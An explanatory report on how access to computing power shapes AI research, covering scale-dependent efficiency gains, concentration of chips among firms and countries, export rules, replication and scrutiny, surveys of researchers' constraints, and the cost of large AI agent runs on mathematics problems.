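The difference now peaks near 0.37 after a little over four years and is still about 0.25 after ten. It takes 19 years to fall to 0.09, the level the original example reached in year 10. In year 10, the small developer is about seven years behind the frontier, compared with 4.8 in the original example.

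The gap still closes eventually, because the theorem of Fogelson and colleagues for bounded measures holds for any two growth rates. The example also somewhat overstates the small developer's disadvantage, because it starts at 10²⁰ operations, well above the scale of the ablation experiments. Extending the fitted curves to that level gives a gain of roughly 300-fold over 11 years, or 1.7-fold a year, and a difference of about 0.21 in year 10. Cheaper chips would also move the small developer up the curve over time.

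### Finding improvements without large runs

Scale also affects who discovers improvements. Suppose a new method has a compute-equivalent gain of 1.1 at 10¹⁸ operations, and the gain grows by 25% with each tenfold increase in compute. At 10²⁴ operations, the method would cut the compute needed for a training run by about three-quarters. But a group that can afford only the small run would see a gain that is hard to distinguish from chance, and may well drop the idea.

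Hoffmann's correction may be a real example of a gain that appears only at large scale. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives two likely reasons why it took until 2022. The error mattered little until training runs became huge, and exposing it required a series of very expensive runs. Some methods may fail completely in small models. Epoch AI thinks that training on human feedback and training models to reason would plausibly have been a waste of time in models the size of GPT-2. A laboratory limited to models of that size could have had either idea, tested it competently and concluded that it didn't work.

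Other gains appear only at small scale. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, described many innovations that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". A small group can publish such a method in good faith, and only a company with a large cluster will find out that it fails at large scale.

Forethought argues that large training runs reduce the skill needed to discover better methods. If nobody had invented the transformer until 2026, even a badly built one might beat an LSTM 100-fold at today's scale, so it would be hard to overlook. At small scale, a researcher has to implement a new idea well and tune it carefully before it beats an established method.

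Small groups can get around part of this problem by measuring how a gain changes with scale instead of measuring it at a single scale. In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026), changes to the standard transformer brought gains that increased with scale, and the best reached 1.55-fold at 10²⁰ operations. A run of that size costs about $190 on an H100 at the October 2026 price. A rising trend could persuade someone with more chips to try the method, though the sensitivity of the LSTM results shows that a trend from small runs is a poor guide to the size of the gain at the frontier.

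### The hardware lottery

In a 2020 essay, Sara Hooker used the term "hardware lottery" for cases where a research idea succeeds because it suits the available chips and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. The transformer suits today's chips very well because it can process all the tokens of a text at once during training, so a GPU can do thousands of calculations in parallel. An LSTM has to process the tokens in order. Comparisons that count only operations don't measure this advantage.

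A successful design then attracts more engineering. FlashAttention, a program that speeds up the transformer's central calculation, made some training set-ups three times as fast without improving the model design. GPUs released since 2019 are presumably also better suited to transformers, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

A university that trains an ordinary transformer gets much of this engineering free, but has to start without it if it invents a different design. If the new design takes 30% fewer operations but the hardware performs them at half the speed for lack of good software, each training run takes 40% longer and costs more. A large company can assign engineers to write the missing software or even design a chip, while a doctoral student usually has to pick an idea that already runs well.

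### Methods that help small runs most

Some efficiency gains shrink as scale grows, which can also favour small budgets. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) describes a method whose advantage over standard attention shrank as training compute grew, until the two followed the same trend. In a model with 760 million parameters, that point came at about 48 billion training tokens. The paper also states that recurrent networks, the family that includes LSTMs, are widely known to beat transformers when compute is very limited. Gundlach and colleagues found the transformer well ahead even in their smallest comparisons, so any range of compute in which recurrent networks win must depend on the particular designs.

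Studies disagree about whether new optimisers keep their speed advantage in larger models. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) found that some trained models with under 1 billion parameters 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) found that the advantage stayed near 1.4 times from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters when the learning rate and weight decay were adjusted correctly for each model size, but shrank quickly when they were not. Some gains may therefore seem limited to small models because the larger ones were poorly tuned.

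Data filtering is a stronger example. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, took a sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and made five filtered versions that kept between 2% and 50% of the text. They trained models of many sizes on each version, often repeating the same text. The unfiltered sample gave the worst results when compute was low, but models of 330 million parameters or more did best on it when given enough compute. Large models also learned something from documents whose words were in random order.

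The value of filtering training data depends on compute relative to the supply of text. Mohri and colleagues predict that training on the full 240-trillion-token archive could beat training on a standard filtered version at about 10³⁰ operations, 100,000 times the European Union's threshold for the largest models. Filtering should therefore remain useful to everyone for some time, but its advantage shrinks as compute budgets grow.

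In Dwarkesh's experiment at 10¹⁹ operations, better data improved efficiency 12-fold between 2019 and 2025, while better model recipes improved it only 3.7-fold. Careful data selection probably helps small models so much because they have little capacity to waste on poor text. The text collections in that experiment are public, so a university can benefit from years of filtering without paying for it.

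## Who runs large experiments

Methods that help only in large training runs are most useful to the organisations that can afford such runs. In the early 2010s, many of these organisations were universities. Today nearly all of them are companies, and most of their chips are in the United States.

### Papers before and after 2012

Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, measured how participation in AI research changed after deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, took off. They collected 171,394 papers published between 2000 and 2019 at 57 leading computer science conferences, 10 on AI and 47 on other subjects, such as mobile computing. They used the 2012 ImageNet contest, which a neural network trained on GPUs unexpectedly won, as the turning point. Deep learning then transformed AI but had much less effect on the rest of computer science.

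Ahmed and Wahed used the other 47 conferences to estimate what would have happened in AI without deep learning. Their method, generalised synthetic control, combines the non-AI conferences so that the combination closely matches the AI conferences before 2012. It then predicts how many papers each group of institutions would have published at the AI conferences afterwards. The estimated effect is the difference between the actual and predicted numbers.

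In the main analysis, a paper counts for a group if at least one author works there, so a paper by Google and Stanford counts fully for both. A second analysis divides the credit for each paper among its authors. All figures in the table are papers per conference per year.

| Group | Average, all 57 conferences | Estimated effect, full credit | Estimated effect, shared credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46 large technology firms | 23 | +44 | +22 |
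| Universities ranked 1–50 | 67 | +40 | +18 |
| Ranked 51–100 | 35 | no clear effect | −6 |
| Ranked 101–200 | 32 | no clear effect | −6 |
| Ranked 201–300 | 20 | −14 | −12 |
| Ranked 301–500 | 22 | −6 | −7 |

With shared credit, every group of universities outside the top 50 lost ground. Joint papers account for both the difference between the two columns and most of the firms' gain. Papers by firms alone rose by 8, while papers by firms and universities together rose by 41. Of these, 26 involved a top-50 university and 4 a university ranked 301–500. Ahmed and Wahed suggest that the firms had chips and data while the top universities had people who knew how to use them.

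The estimates adjust for the size of each conference, so a loss of 14 papers means 14 fewer than expected at a conference that large. A lower-ranked university could publish more AI papers every year and still have a negative estimate.

To check their results, Ahmed and Wahed pretended that the turning point had come in 2009 and, separately, treated software engineering conferences as if they were AI conferences. They found no effect in either case. When they used a different university ranking, the top 50's gain fell from 40 papers to 19, but the loss for universities ranked 201–300 stayed at about 15.

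These checks are good evidence that something changed in AI around 2012, but they do not show that computing caused the divergence. AI also became commercially valuable in those years, which gave firms a reason to hire researchers and publish. Ahmed and Wahed cite a count of 180 professors whom large firms recruited from North American universities between 2004 and 2018. The firms also had huge private datasets. Lower-ranked universities were short of money for researchers and data as well as computing, so a lack of computing is only one possible explanation.

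To isolate the role of computing, Ahmed and Wahed used OpenAI's yearly estimates of the compute behind the best-known models, and found that firms published more papers as that compute grew. But the estimates provide only one number per year, and anything else that grew over the same period, such as salaries or investment, could have produced a similar result. They acknowledge that firms may also have moved their research from other fields into AI, which would reduce the number of papers in the comparison group and exaggerate the effect.

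Between 2012 and 2018, firms and top universities mentioned GPUs more often in their abstracts at AAAI, a major AI conference, than lower-ranked universities did. Lower-ranked universities wrote more about computational cost and older methods, such as support vector machines. A shortage of GPUs at these universities could explain the pattern, but so could a shortage of people trained in deep learning.

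### Who trains the largest models

*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) examines the quarter of models that took the most compute for their time, from a list of about 650 notable models. Academic laboratories built about 65% of these in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. By 2022, companies working alone accounted for around 81%.

The largest academic model trained on unlabelled data was ProtT5-XXL, which learned from protein sequences on supercomputers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. It took less than 1% of the training compute of the largest industrial model. Of the 23 models with over a billion parameters released in 2022, companies alone produced 16 and universities alone produced one.

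Besiroglu and colleagues attribute the gap partly to money, partly to the engineers needed to run large clusters, and partly to the cheap access to compute that researchers have at companies with their own clouds. They also point out that academic research is more varied and often needs less compute. The academic share of large models could therefore have fallen even if every academic had had enough chips.

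The data in these two studies end in 2019 and 2022. For 2025, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 95 notable models. Companies produced 87 of them (91.6%), universities one, joint teams five, and other kinds of organisation the remaining two. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba together released 42 of the 95 (44%).

The new figures cover all notable models rather than only the most compute-intensive, so they do not continue the earlier series. Both counts rely on versions of a list that Epoch AI maintains, so they are not independent evidence. A model can qualify for the list by beating previous results, attracting many citations or having historical importance, all of which favour large models. Besiroglu and colleagues excluded models that qualified only because they were widely used or deployed somewhere important, since universities, unlike companies, generally have no customers.

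Stanford HAI warns that the list does not cover every model. A 1-billion-parameter model that a doctoral student trains to test a hypothesis would rarely appear on it, so universities certainly trained more than one model in 2025. The list is good evidence of who builds influential models, but much weaker evidence of who does research.

Published papers can't fill this gap because they seldom give enough detail about hardware. Besiroglu and colleagues sampled 519 papers from NeurIPS 2021, another leading AI conference, and could work out the training compute for only 109. Among papers that described their hardware, teams with industry authors reported set-ups about five times as powerful as those of academic teams. About 30% of the industry teams had better equipment than the best-equipped academics. These figures could be misleading if better-equipped teams are more likely to describe their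 hardware.

The gap between universities and the largest companies is far wider. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 17-fold from the end of 2023 to the end of 2025, and that the company used roughly half of its compute for research and development in 2025. Half of its capacity at the end of 2025 would equal about 870,000 H100 GPUs, while a typical academic in Khandelwal's 2024 survey could use one to eight GPUs.

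### Where the chips are

Epoch AI uses customs records and data on domestic production to estimate where AI chips end up. Its *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the computing power added since 2022 went to the United States. Epoch AI also found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

| Measure | United States | China | Some other countries |
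|---|---|---|---|
| AI computing added since 2022 (Epoch AI) | 72% | about 10% | |
| Performance of known GPU clusters, May 2025 (Epoch AI) | about 75% | 15% | |
| Notable models, 2025 (Stanford HAI) | 50 | 30 | South Korea 5, France 1 |
| Data centres of all kinds, 2025 (Stanford HAI) | 5,427 | 449 | Germany 529, Brazil 197, Mexico 173, India 153 |

The Chinese figures are less certain than the American ones. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats data on China's clusters as lower bounds, because they include only verified systems and China publishes little about its computing infrastructure. The data-centre counts are a poor guide to AI capacity in any country, because a small server building counts as much as a site with 100,000 GPUs.

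Most researchers without their own chips would have to rent them from a cloud company. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) maps the countries where the largest providers offer AI chips. It calls countries with chips suitable for training the "Compute North", those with chips mainly suited to running finished models the "Compute South", and those with no public AI cloud "Compute Deserts".

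Most of the world falls into the last group. A census by researchers at Oxford, described in ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, found 225 cloud regions, each a cluster of large, connected data centres. The 132 regions with AI chips were in 33 countries, only 24 of which had the infrastructure to train models. The OECD, which uses the same approach, says the nine providers it covers receive over 70% of the world's spending on public clouds.

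A cloud map shows which chips each location offers but not how many. The OECD now classifies each location by its most capable chip, so a site with a handful of A100s gets the same rating as one with thousands. The map is also a poor guide to who can use the chips, because a researcher in Ghana can rent a GPU in Germany. Distance matters more when the law requires data to stay in the country or a slow connection makes it hard to upload a large dataset.

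### Researchers in Africa, Latin America and South Asia

African researchers have mostly had to rent computing in Europe or the United States, according to *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* (2026). The continent has over 140 commercial data centres, 64 of them in South Africa and most of the rest in Nigeria, Egypt and Kenya. Daily blackouts in much of West and Central Africa discourage cloud companies from building there. They would also make it hard for a university to run its own machine, because each power cut interrupts training and destroys any work since the last saved copy.

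Renting computing power abroad costs foreign currency, and the price does not adjust to local incomes. At $11,000, the 7-billion-parameter run in the earlier cost table would cost about 20 months of average Kenyan pay. *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, a World Bank paper (Lokshin, 2026), models the cost of producing AI computing in 85 countries. Hardware accounts for most of the cost and sells at a world price, so total costs differ between countries by only 12–20%. Cheap electricity therefore gives poorer countries little advantage, and small difficulties with finance, regulation or buyers' trust can cancel it out.

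The larger Latin American governments could probably afford to train their own language models. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025) estimates that Brazil or Mexico could train a usable national model for $8–14 million with H100s, or for more than twice as much, $19–32 million, with older A100s. Training one national model would not necessarily give a country's universities regular access to the chips.

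There is less evidence on South Asia. India has about as many data centres as Italy or Poland, despite having many times the population of either, but this count does not measure how many GPUs an Indian researcher can book. Public programmes, which vary widely between countries, may fill some of the gap in access.

Slow and expensive internet access adds to these problems. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) cites figures showing that 37% of people in Africa use the internet, compared with 67% worldwide. It argues that poor infrastructure makes it harder to collect and process local data, so AI systems underrepresent local languages and cultures. Researchers could partly compensate by fine-tuning a downloaded model on one GPU, but they would still need data in the local language.

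### How US export rules affect access

American companies design most of the world's AI chips, so US export rules affect researchers far beyond the United States. In January 2025 the US government issued a rule that sorted every country into a category for chip exports and extended controls to the parameters of some models. A participant in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* observed that the whole world had never been classified this way before. The government announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule.

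China still faces tight restrictions on buying US AI chips, although the US has approved many sales. AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports approvals for 879,000 chips from December 2025 to May 2026, including 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba and 43,000 for Baidu. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) adds that the records are marked "Approved, not shipped", so they don't show how many chips arrived.

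Epoch AI estimates that chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 had as much computing power as 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total. Chinese manufacturers supply much less computing power than Nvidia, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce under 4% as much as Nvidia in 2026.

None of these figures covers Chinese universities separately. The approvals were for companies, and smuggled chips presumably go to buyers who can pay a premium, so under the restrictions universities are probably among the last to get chips. The restrictions may also affect researchers elsewhere, because many of the best open-weight models come from Chinese companies. If a chip shortage delays the next one, a university in Brazil or Canada that planned to download it will have to wait.

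### Replication

If few organisations can run an experiment, few can repeat it to check the result. Most studies of this problem measure whether outsiders receive the materials they would need. Besiroglu and colleagues examined 94 NeurIPS papers that introduced new models. They estimated that all-academic teams published their code 81% of the time, and that all-company teams would do so about 49% of the time. The sample is small, and the reported standard error implies that the company rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 80%.

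The most influential models are now much less open than those papers. Stanford HAI found that developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, and only four with fully open training code. In 2020 the two groups were about equal in size. Companies have also had more reason since then to keep their methods secret from competitors, so computing may not be the main cause of the change.

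A group without chips cannot repeat a large run, even if it has the code. Repeating the 70-billion-parameter run in the cost table would cost $1.1 million, and a successful repeat would only confirm what was already known. Groups can test the result with small models, but some effects appear only at large scale, so a failed test would not refute it.

Large companies sometimes correct one another. Hoffmann's group at DeepMind, for example, corrected the advice from Kaplan's group at OpenAI on how to balance parameters and data. If more groups had had enough chips, someone might have found the mistake sooner, but this argument relies on a single case. None of the studies estimates how many large-scale results outsiders would fail to reproduce.

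### Outside scrutiny of influential models

Testing a finished model requires far less computing than training one, but outsiders need access to the model. Google, for example, released its language model BERT in 2018. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the number of NeurIPS papers studying BERT or its close relatives more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, to 65, or about 3% of the conference's papers. Most of the researchers who wrote them could never have trained a comparable model, but they could download BERT.

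In 2025 developers offered 45 of the 95 notable models through an API, which lets outsiders send queries but not examine the parameters. Developers also disclose less than they used to about how they build their models. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates their disclosures, fell from 58 to 40, according to a Fudan University commentary on the AI Index. These figures measure what developers reveal, so they are only indirect evidence of how much scrutiny the models receive.

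Outside audits of AI systems are especially rare in poorer countries. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) notes that researchers have documented 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector, in areas such as health care and policing. Yet over a decade, the auditing organisation Eticas found very few published outside audits across Africa, Latin America and much of Asia, fewer than the number of companies offering AI audits in the United Kingdom alone. The true number may be higher, because private audits are harder to count. Much of this work depends on access to public records and trained auditors, so more GPUs would do little to help.

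Besiroglu and colleagues argue that academics make good critics because they do not depend on the companies they study. They mention a 2021 paper by Emily Bender and colleagues on the risks of large language models, after which a co-author at Google reportedly lost their job. Companies have some incentive to find faults in their own products, but they may rush a release to beat a competitor, and customers may not recognise the risks. This is a strong argument for independent critics but a weaker one for giving them large clusters, since Bender's criticisms did not require one.

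Some kinds of scrutiny need a lot of computing. Suppose a model gives biased medical advice and outsiders suspect one part of its training data. They can document the bias with a few thousand queries, but to establish the cause they may have to retrain the model without that data. For a large model, usually only the developer or a competitor can do this. Besiroglu and colleagues therefore want publicly funded computing to favour research on safety and on how models work. They also want privileged access for researchers and independent audits of companies' claims.

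### Which questions researchers choose

Companies and universities study different subjects. Besiroglu and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million publications in 25 areas of machine learning. When abstracts in an area used 10% more words related to computing, the share of papers by academics alone fell by 1.73%, and by 2.76% in language modelling. But their word list includes "size", "memory", "expensive" and "CO2", so a paper about making small models cheaper could count as compute-intensive.

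They also found that engineering problems, such as how to spread training over many chips, were common in leading industry papers on language processing but rare in leading academic ones. This seems almost inevitable, since someone with four GPUs has little reason to study how to coordinate 10,000.

Whether the difference harms science is harder to measure. Besiroglu and colleagues fear that companies will neglect problems with little commercial return, such as tropical diseases and languages with few online texts. Ahmed and Wahed cite research suggesting that firms and elite universities concentrate on a narrower range of AI methods. But they also cite evidence that links with industry can increase the number of influential papers researchers publish, perhaps because each side specialises in what it does best. Among studies of other sciences, one found that industry pushed scientists towards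 more speculative research, and another found that it pushed them towards more applied work.

Universities could gain from specialising. In 2020 AAAI held a debate on whether academics should concentrate on problems that do not immediately interest industry. A department may train fewer large models because it has chosen to work on such problems or because it couldn't get the chips. Publication records do not show which reason applies, so some researchers have surveyed academics about what limits their work.

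## Whether computing power is what holds researchers back

An extra thousand GPU-hours helps a research group only if the group also has usable data and someone who can run the experiment. In *Resource Democratization*, Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues (2024) asked American AI researchers whether computing power was what held back their work, and found that more of them were short of people and data than of computing power.

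### What American researchers said in 2022

The Georgetown University team listed 27,172 authors at US institutions who had published in 20 leading AI journals and conferences between 2016 and 2021. Industry researchers publish less often there, so the team added 3,894 people from LinkedIn who worked as machine-learning engineers or had technical jobs at AI start-ups. It received 410 complete and 123 partial responses, from under 2% of the people listed. Of those who finished, 274 worked in academia, 120 in industry and 14 in government.

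Respondents described the project from the previous five years that had contributed most to their field and the one that had used the most computing. For 67%, these were the same project. Respondents then rated how much different factors had mattered to the project that contributed most, and said what they would buy first if their current budget doubled.

| Question | Talent | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
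| Very or extremely important to the project's success | 90% | 52% | 51% |
| First priority if the budget doubled | 52% | about 20% | about 20% |

Respondents had also rejected or abandoned projects for lack of data or people more often than for lack of computing power. Even so, 76% had at least sometimes revised a project in the previous two years because they had too little computing power, and only 43% had never rejected one for that reason.

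Gelles and colleagues found little evidence that academics used less computing than people in industry. Academics had spent significantly less money on their most compute-intensive project, but the two groups reported similar numbers of GPU-hours. Spending is a poor measure of computing use because 82% of academics used machines on their own premises, which may cost a project nothing. GPU-hours are also an imperfect measure because academics may have had slower chips. An A100, for example, is rated about two and a half times as fast as its predecessor, the V100, so the same number of GPU-hours could represent very different amounts of computing.

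More academics than industry researchers said their need for computing had grown faster than their access to it. Yet academics were not significantly more worried than industry researchers that a lack of computing would limit their contributions over the next decade. In both groups, researchers who used more computing were more worried, and the academics who used the most were the most worried of all.

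### What has changed since the survey

The survey ended in July 2022, four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Gelles and colleagues concluded that the heavy computing needs of foundation models (large models that others can adapt to many tasks) affected only a small minority of AI researchers. That minority has since grown. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* that foundation model papers rose from 2% of those accepted at leading conferences in 2022 to 35% in 2024.

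Most of this new research doesn't involve training a large model from scratch. About 49% of the papers examined how finished models behave or perform, 36% adapted existing models, and 13% concerned the main training run. Many researchers who moved into the field could therefore work with a few GPUs, and the typical number of GPUs per project stayed fairly steady from 2022 to 2024.

The chips themselves became much faster. In *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026) calculated the combined rated speed of the largest set-up that each paper reported at three language-research conferences. The median rose about 14-fold between 2020 and 2025, so a laboratory that kept its 2020 machines would have fallen far behind others. The 2022 survey is therefore a weak guide to how many researchers lack computing power today, and no later survey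 seems to have repeated its questions.

### Computing, citations and funding

Hao and colleagues searched 34,828 papers accepted at eight conferences between 2022 and 2024 and found 5,889 on foundation models. They added papers rejected by or withdrawn from ICLR, one of the eight conferences. In the combined set, 4,851 papers had a senior author at a university and 1,425 had one at a company. A joint paper counts as academic if its senior author is a professor, even if a company supplied all the chips. The 611 universities averaged 7.9 papers each and the 163 companies averaged 8.7, though Google and Microsoft each produced more than any university.

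Papers that used more computing power tended to receive more citations. The correlation was modest for the number of GPUs and stronger for their combined speed. Hao and colleagues also report a correlation between computing power and national funding, but the funding data are limited because only about 15% of the papers named a funding country and agency. Governments supported about 85% of the papers with funding information, and a country's income per person did not consistently predict how many funded papers it produced.

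One study found no strong correlation between how much computing power a paper used and whether its senior author worked in academia or industry. The median accepted paper used four GPUs, which many universities can supply. But the mean was 46, because a few projects used enormous clusters, and companies dominated the group that used the most computing power. Academic and industry projects can therefore use similar amounts of computing power in the middle of the distribution but very different amounts at the top.

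The published figures are also incomplete. Only 16.5% of the papers stated how many GPUs they had used, so Hao and colleagues surveyed 229 first authors about 312 papers between September and December 2024. For 140 papers, they could compare the answers with the published numbers. In 46% of these, the authors had used more GPUs than the paper reported, and in 15%, fewer. Some respondents said they had used the extra GPUs for experiments they left out of the paper.

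Chen and colleagues had better data for measuring how computing power relates to citations. Of the 13,921 papers they collected, 5,360 stated both the type and the number of GPUs. In each year from 2020 to 2023, the fifth of papers reporting the most computing power accounted for 84–90% of the reported total but only 27–32% of the citations. After adjusting for topic, year, conference and team size, papers with ten times the computing power ranked 3.5 percentile points higher in citations. On a second ranking the difference was 1.3 points, small enough to be due to chance.

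Neither comparison with citations accounts for running time, although Hao and colleagues asked authors about it in their survey. A paper that used eight A100s for an hour would count the same as one that used them for a month. This probably blurs the relationship between computing and citations, which could be stronger than it appears. But it would have to be much stronger for computing to explain why some published papers become influential and most do not.

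### Researchers and projects missing from the data

Citation counts leave out projects that researchers abandoned for lack of chips. The survey by Hao and colleagues also leaves them out, because it accepted responses only about papers that authors had completed and posted publicly. Hao and colleagues also compared accepted ICLR papers with rejected ones and found that rejected papers had used somewhat less computing on average, although the two distributions were very similar. This comparison also misses abandoned projects, since the researchers behind rejected papers had managed to run their experiments.

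Most of the people on Gelles and colleagues' list had already published in a leading journal or conference. The list left out students who could not finish a first paper and researchers whose work never reached those outlets. Gelles and colleagues note that about a third of the university email domains in their study belonged to institutions ranked below 200th in the world, but that count includes everyone they invited, so it does not show how many people at those universities replied.

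Researchers also choose questions that their computing power can handle. One respondent told Gelles and colleagues, "I'm intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things", and added that such projects could fill several lifetimes. In AIhub's interview *Is compute the binding constraint on AI research?* (2024), Gelles and Kinoshita said the key to their results was that academics without much computing had already settled into subfields that needed little of it. They added that more computing might still benefit newcomers and could make new problems solvable.

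An invented example shows how much a survey could miss. Suppose 40 of 100 doctoral students want to run large experiments but have no access to a cluster. Ten leave research, 25 switch to smaller questions and five persist. If the students who switched now have all the computing they need, only five of the remaining 90, or about 6%, will report a shortage when surveyed. Yet the shortage changed the careers of 35% of the original group.

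Besiroglu and colleagues found that between 2012 and 2021, words related to computing became 33% more common in the abstracts of industry papers but only 18% more common in those of academic papers. They think academics are moving towards topics that need less computing power and towards models that companies have already trained, though some may have preferred those topics anyway.

Selection can also exaggerate the importance of computing. People frustrated by a shortage may be more willing to fill in a survey about it. Well-known groups win more grants, buy more chips and attract more citations, so their papers might do better even on ordinary machines. When Chen and colleagues adjusted for authors' earlier citations, experience and institutions, the gain from ten times the computing power fell only from 3.1 to 2.7 percentile points in the papers they could compare. Differences in talent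 or ambition that publication records don't show could still explain the remaining 2.7 points.

### Looking for cause and effect

No study seems to have measured what happens to AI researchers' work when their access to computing changes for reasons outside their control. Three kinds of event would make such a study possible:

- **A new cluster.** Researchers could compare a university's output and choice of topics before and after it opens a cluster with those of similar universities that did not get one.
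- **An allocation cut-off.** If a programme gives chips to every proposal that scores 70 or more, applicants with 69 and 71 should be nearly equal in quality. A later difference between them would probably come from the chips.
- **A loss of access.** A breakdown, an expired grant or a new export rule could show which projects researchers abandon first.

The cut-off design would probably give the clearest answer, because both groups of applicants would have wanted the same thing at the same time. It would still miss anyone who did not apply. The effect of a new cluster is harder to interpret, since a university that buys one often hires AI researchers in the same year.

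*Drivers and Barriers of AI Adoption and Use in Scientific Research* (Bianchini, Müller and Pelletier, 2023) compared scientists who had adopted AI with matched scientists who had not. The adopters were 76,344 scientists outside computer science who first used AI in a paper between 2012 and 2020. Having a supercomputer at their own institution was clearly associated with adopting AI only in chemistry and the medical sciences.

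The study by Bianchini and colleagues is weak evidence that computing doesn't matter. They asked Perplexity, an AI search engine, which institutions had a supercomputer. They did not ask when each machine arrived, so they could not compare the years before and after. Scientists can also use machines elsewhere, and many university supercomputers mainly run simulations. The study period ended before most scientists had heard of large language models.

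### Engineers, data and other shortages

In the same study, Bianchini and colleagues found that scientists were more likely to adopt AI if they had previously worked with computer scientists, people experienced in AI or early-career researchers. They think these collaborators help scientists see what AI could do in their own field. But scientists with many computer scientists among their collaborators were less likely to use AI again, perhaps because the skills stayed with the specialists.

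The journal *Nature* surveyed more than 1,600 researchers in 2023. Among those who had tried AI, 80% said that a lack of skills or skilled researchers kept them from using it more. Half mentioned funding, 35% computing and 30% data. Most of them were presumably applying AI to other sciences, which often takes less computing than developing new AI methods.

A research group could spend the same money on any of several of these shortages. Suppose an engineer costs a university $150,000 a year, including benefits. At the October 2026 price of $2.74 an hour, that sum would rent six H100s around the clock for a year, or pay for 13 training runs of the 7-billion-parameter model in the earlier cost table. Hiring the engineer makes more sense if the group has idle chips, and renting more chips makes more sense if its engineer already spends weeks waiting for them. Grants can pay for either, which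 may be why respondents to Gelles and colleagues' survey chose them more often than any other form of government help. Grants received 325 votes, computing 268, data 238 and technical staff 148.

Universities also have trouble keeping skilled people. The consultancy BCG (2026) reports that more new AI PhDs than ever are moving to industry, and that uncertain federal funding adds to American universities' difficulties. A shortage of computing power may explain some of these departures. In Gelles and colleagues' survey, heavy users of computing were more likely to call access to it an important factor in leaving academia.

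Respondents' comments about data mostly concerned the difficulty of getting clean, well-maintained datasets. More GPUs would do little to help a medical researcher who cannot get permission to use patient records. A language researcher with too few texts might use computing power to generate more, but would still need speakers of the language to check them.

There is much less evidence on electricity and networks. Gelles and colleagues surveyed only people in the United States, where blackouts rarely interrupt training runs. In the parts of Africa with daily power cuts, unreliable electricity could easily be the main limit on researchers, and a free GPU would not fix that.

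### Budgets for AI agents

AI agents can now do some of the work that respondents in 2022 wanted to hire people to do, such as writing code and running experiments. A group without a programmer can therefore pay for agents to do some of that work, so part of the shortage of talent becomes a shortage of money for computing.

The largest documented example comes from mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid motion can break down and produce infinite speeds. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how groups of agents tried different versions of the problem while others worked on easier ones. Nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents over from other problems, gave them that solution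 and passed useful ideas between groups. A group of about 10,000 agents found the Navier–Stokes proof 88 hours after the project began.

The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens while working on Navier–Stokes and 300 billion across all the problems. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, calculated that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's best-known model at the time. At that price of $50 per million tokens, the Navier–Stokes tokens would cost $6.5 million. Both figures leave out the text that the agents read, for which providers also charge. OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

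If 10,000 agents shared the work equally, each wrote about 13 million tokens. The table uses that rate to show what smaller budgets would allow.

| Budget | Tokens at $50 per million | Agents working for 88 hours |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 20 million | 1 or 2 |
| $11,000 | 220 million | about 17 |
| $100,000 | 2 billion | about 150 |
| $6.5 million | 130 billion | about 10,000 |

At the same rate, the 100 agents that solved the problem without viscosity would have cost about $37,000. A research grant could cover that, but no university could have bought the same run, because OpenAI had not released the model. Access to the best agents therefore depends on both price and what companies choose to sell.

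Small teams can still do important work with public models. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, spent almost a year on related problems with the help of Claude and OpenAI's Codex. They had solved one of them before OpenAI began. In November 2026, according to the mathematician Terence Tao, they released a proof that Navier–Stokes can break down even without the outside force that OpenAI's proof requires. Because the team included an Anthropic employee, it was not a typical university group. Collas (2026) notes in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* that language models have solved long-open problems for a few thousand dollars' worth of tokens.

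A large budget matters most in a race. OpenAI started work after hearing a rumour that others had solved two famous problems. It later connected the rumour to Buckmaster and Alpöge, but denies having seen their work. Willison asks whether just knowing that an unpublished solution exists could now prompt somebody to spend millions of dollars to publish one first. If so, a university team that takes a year to solve a problem could do little to protect itself except keep its work secret.

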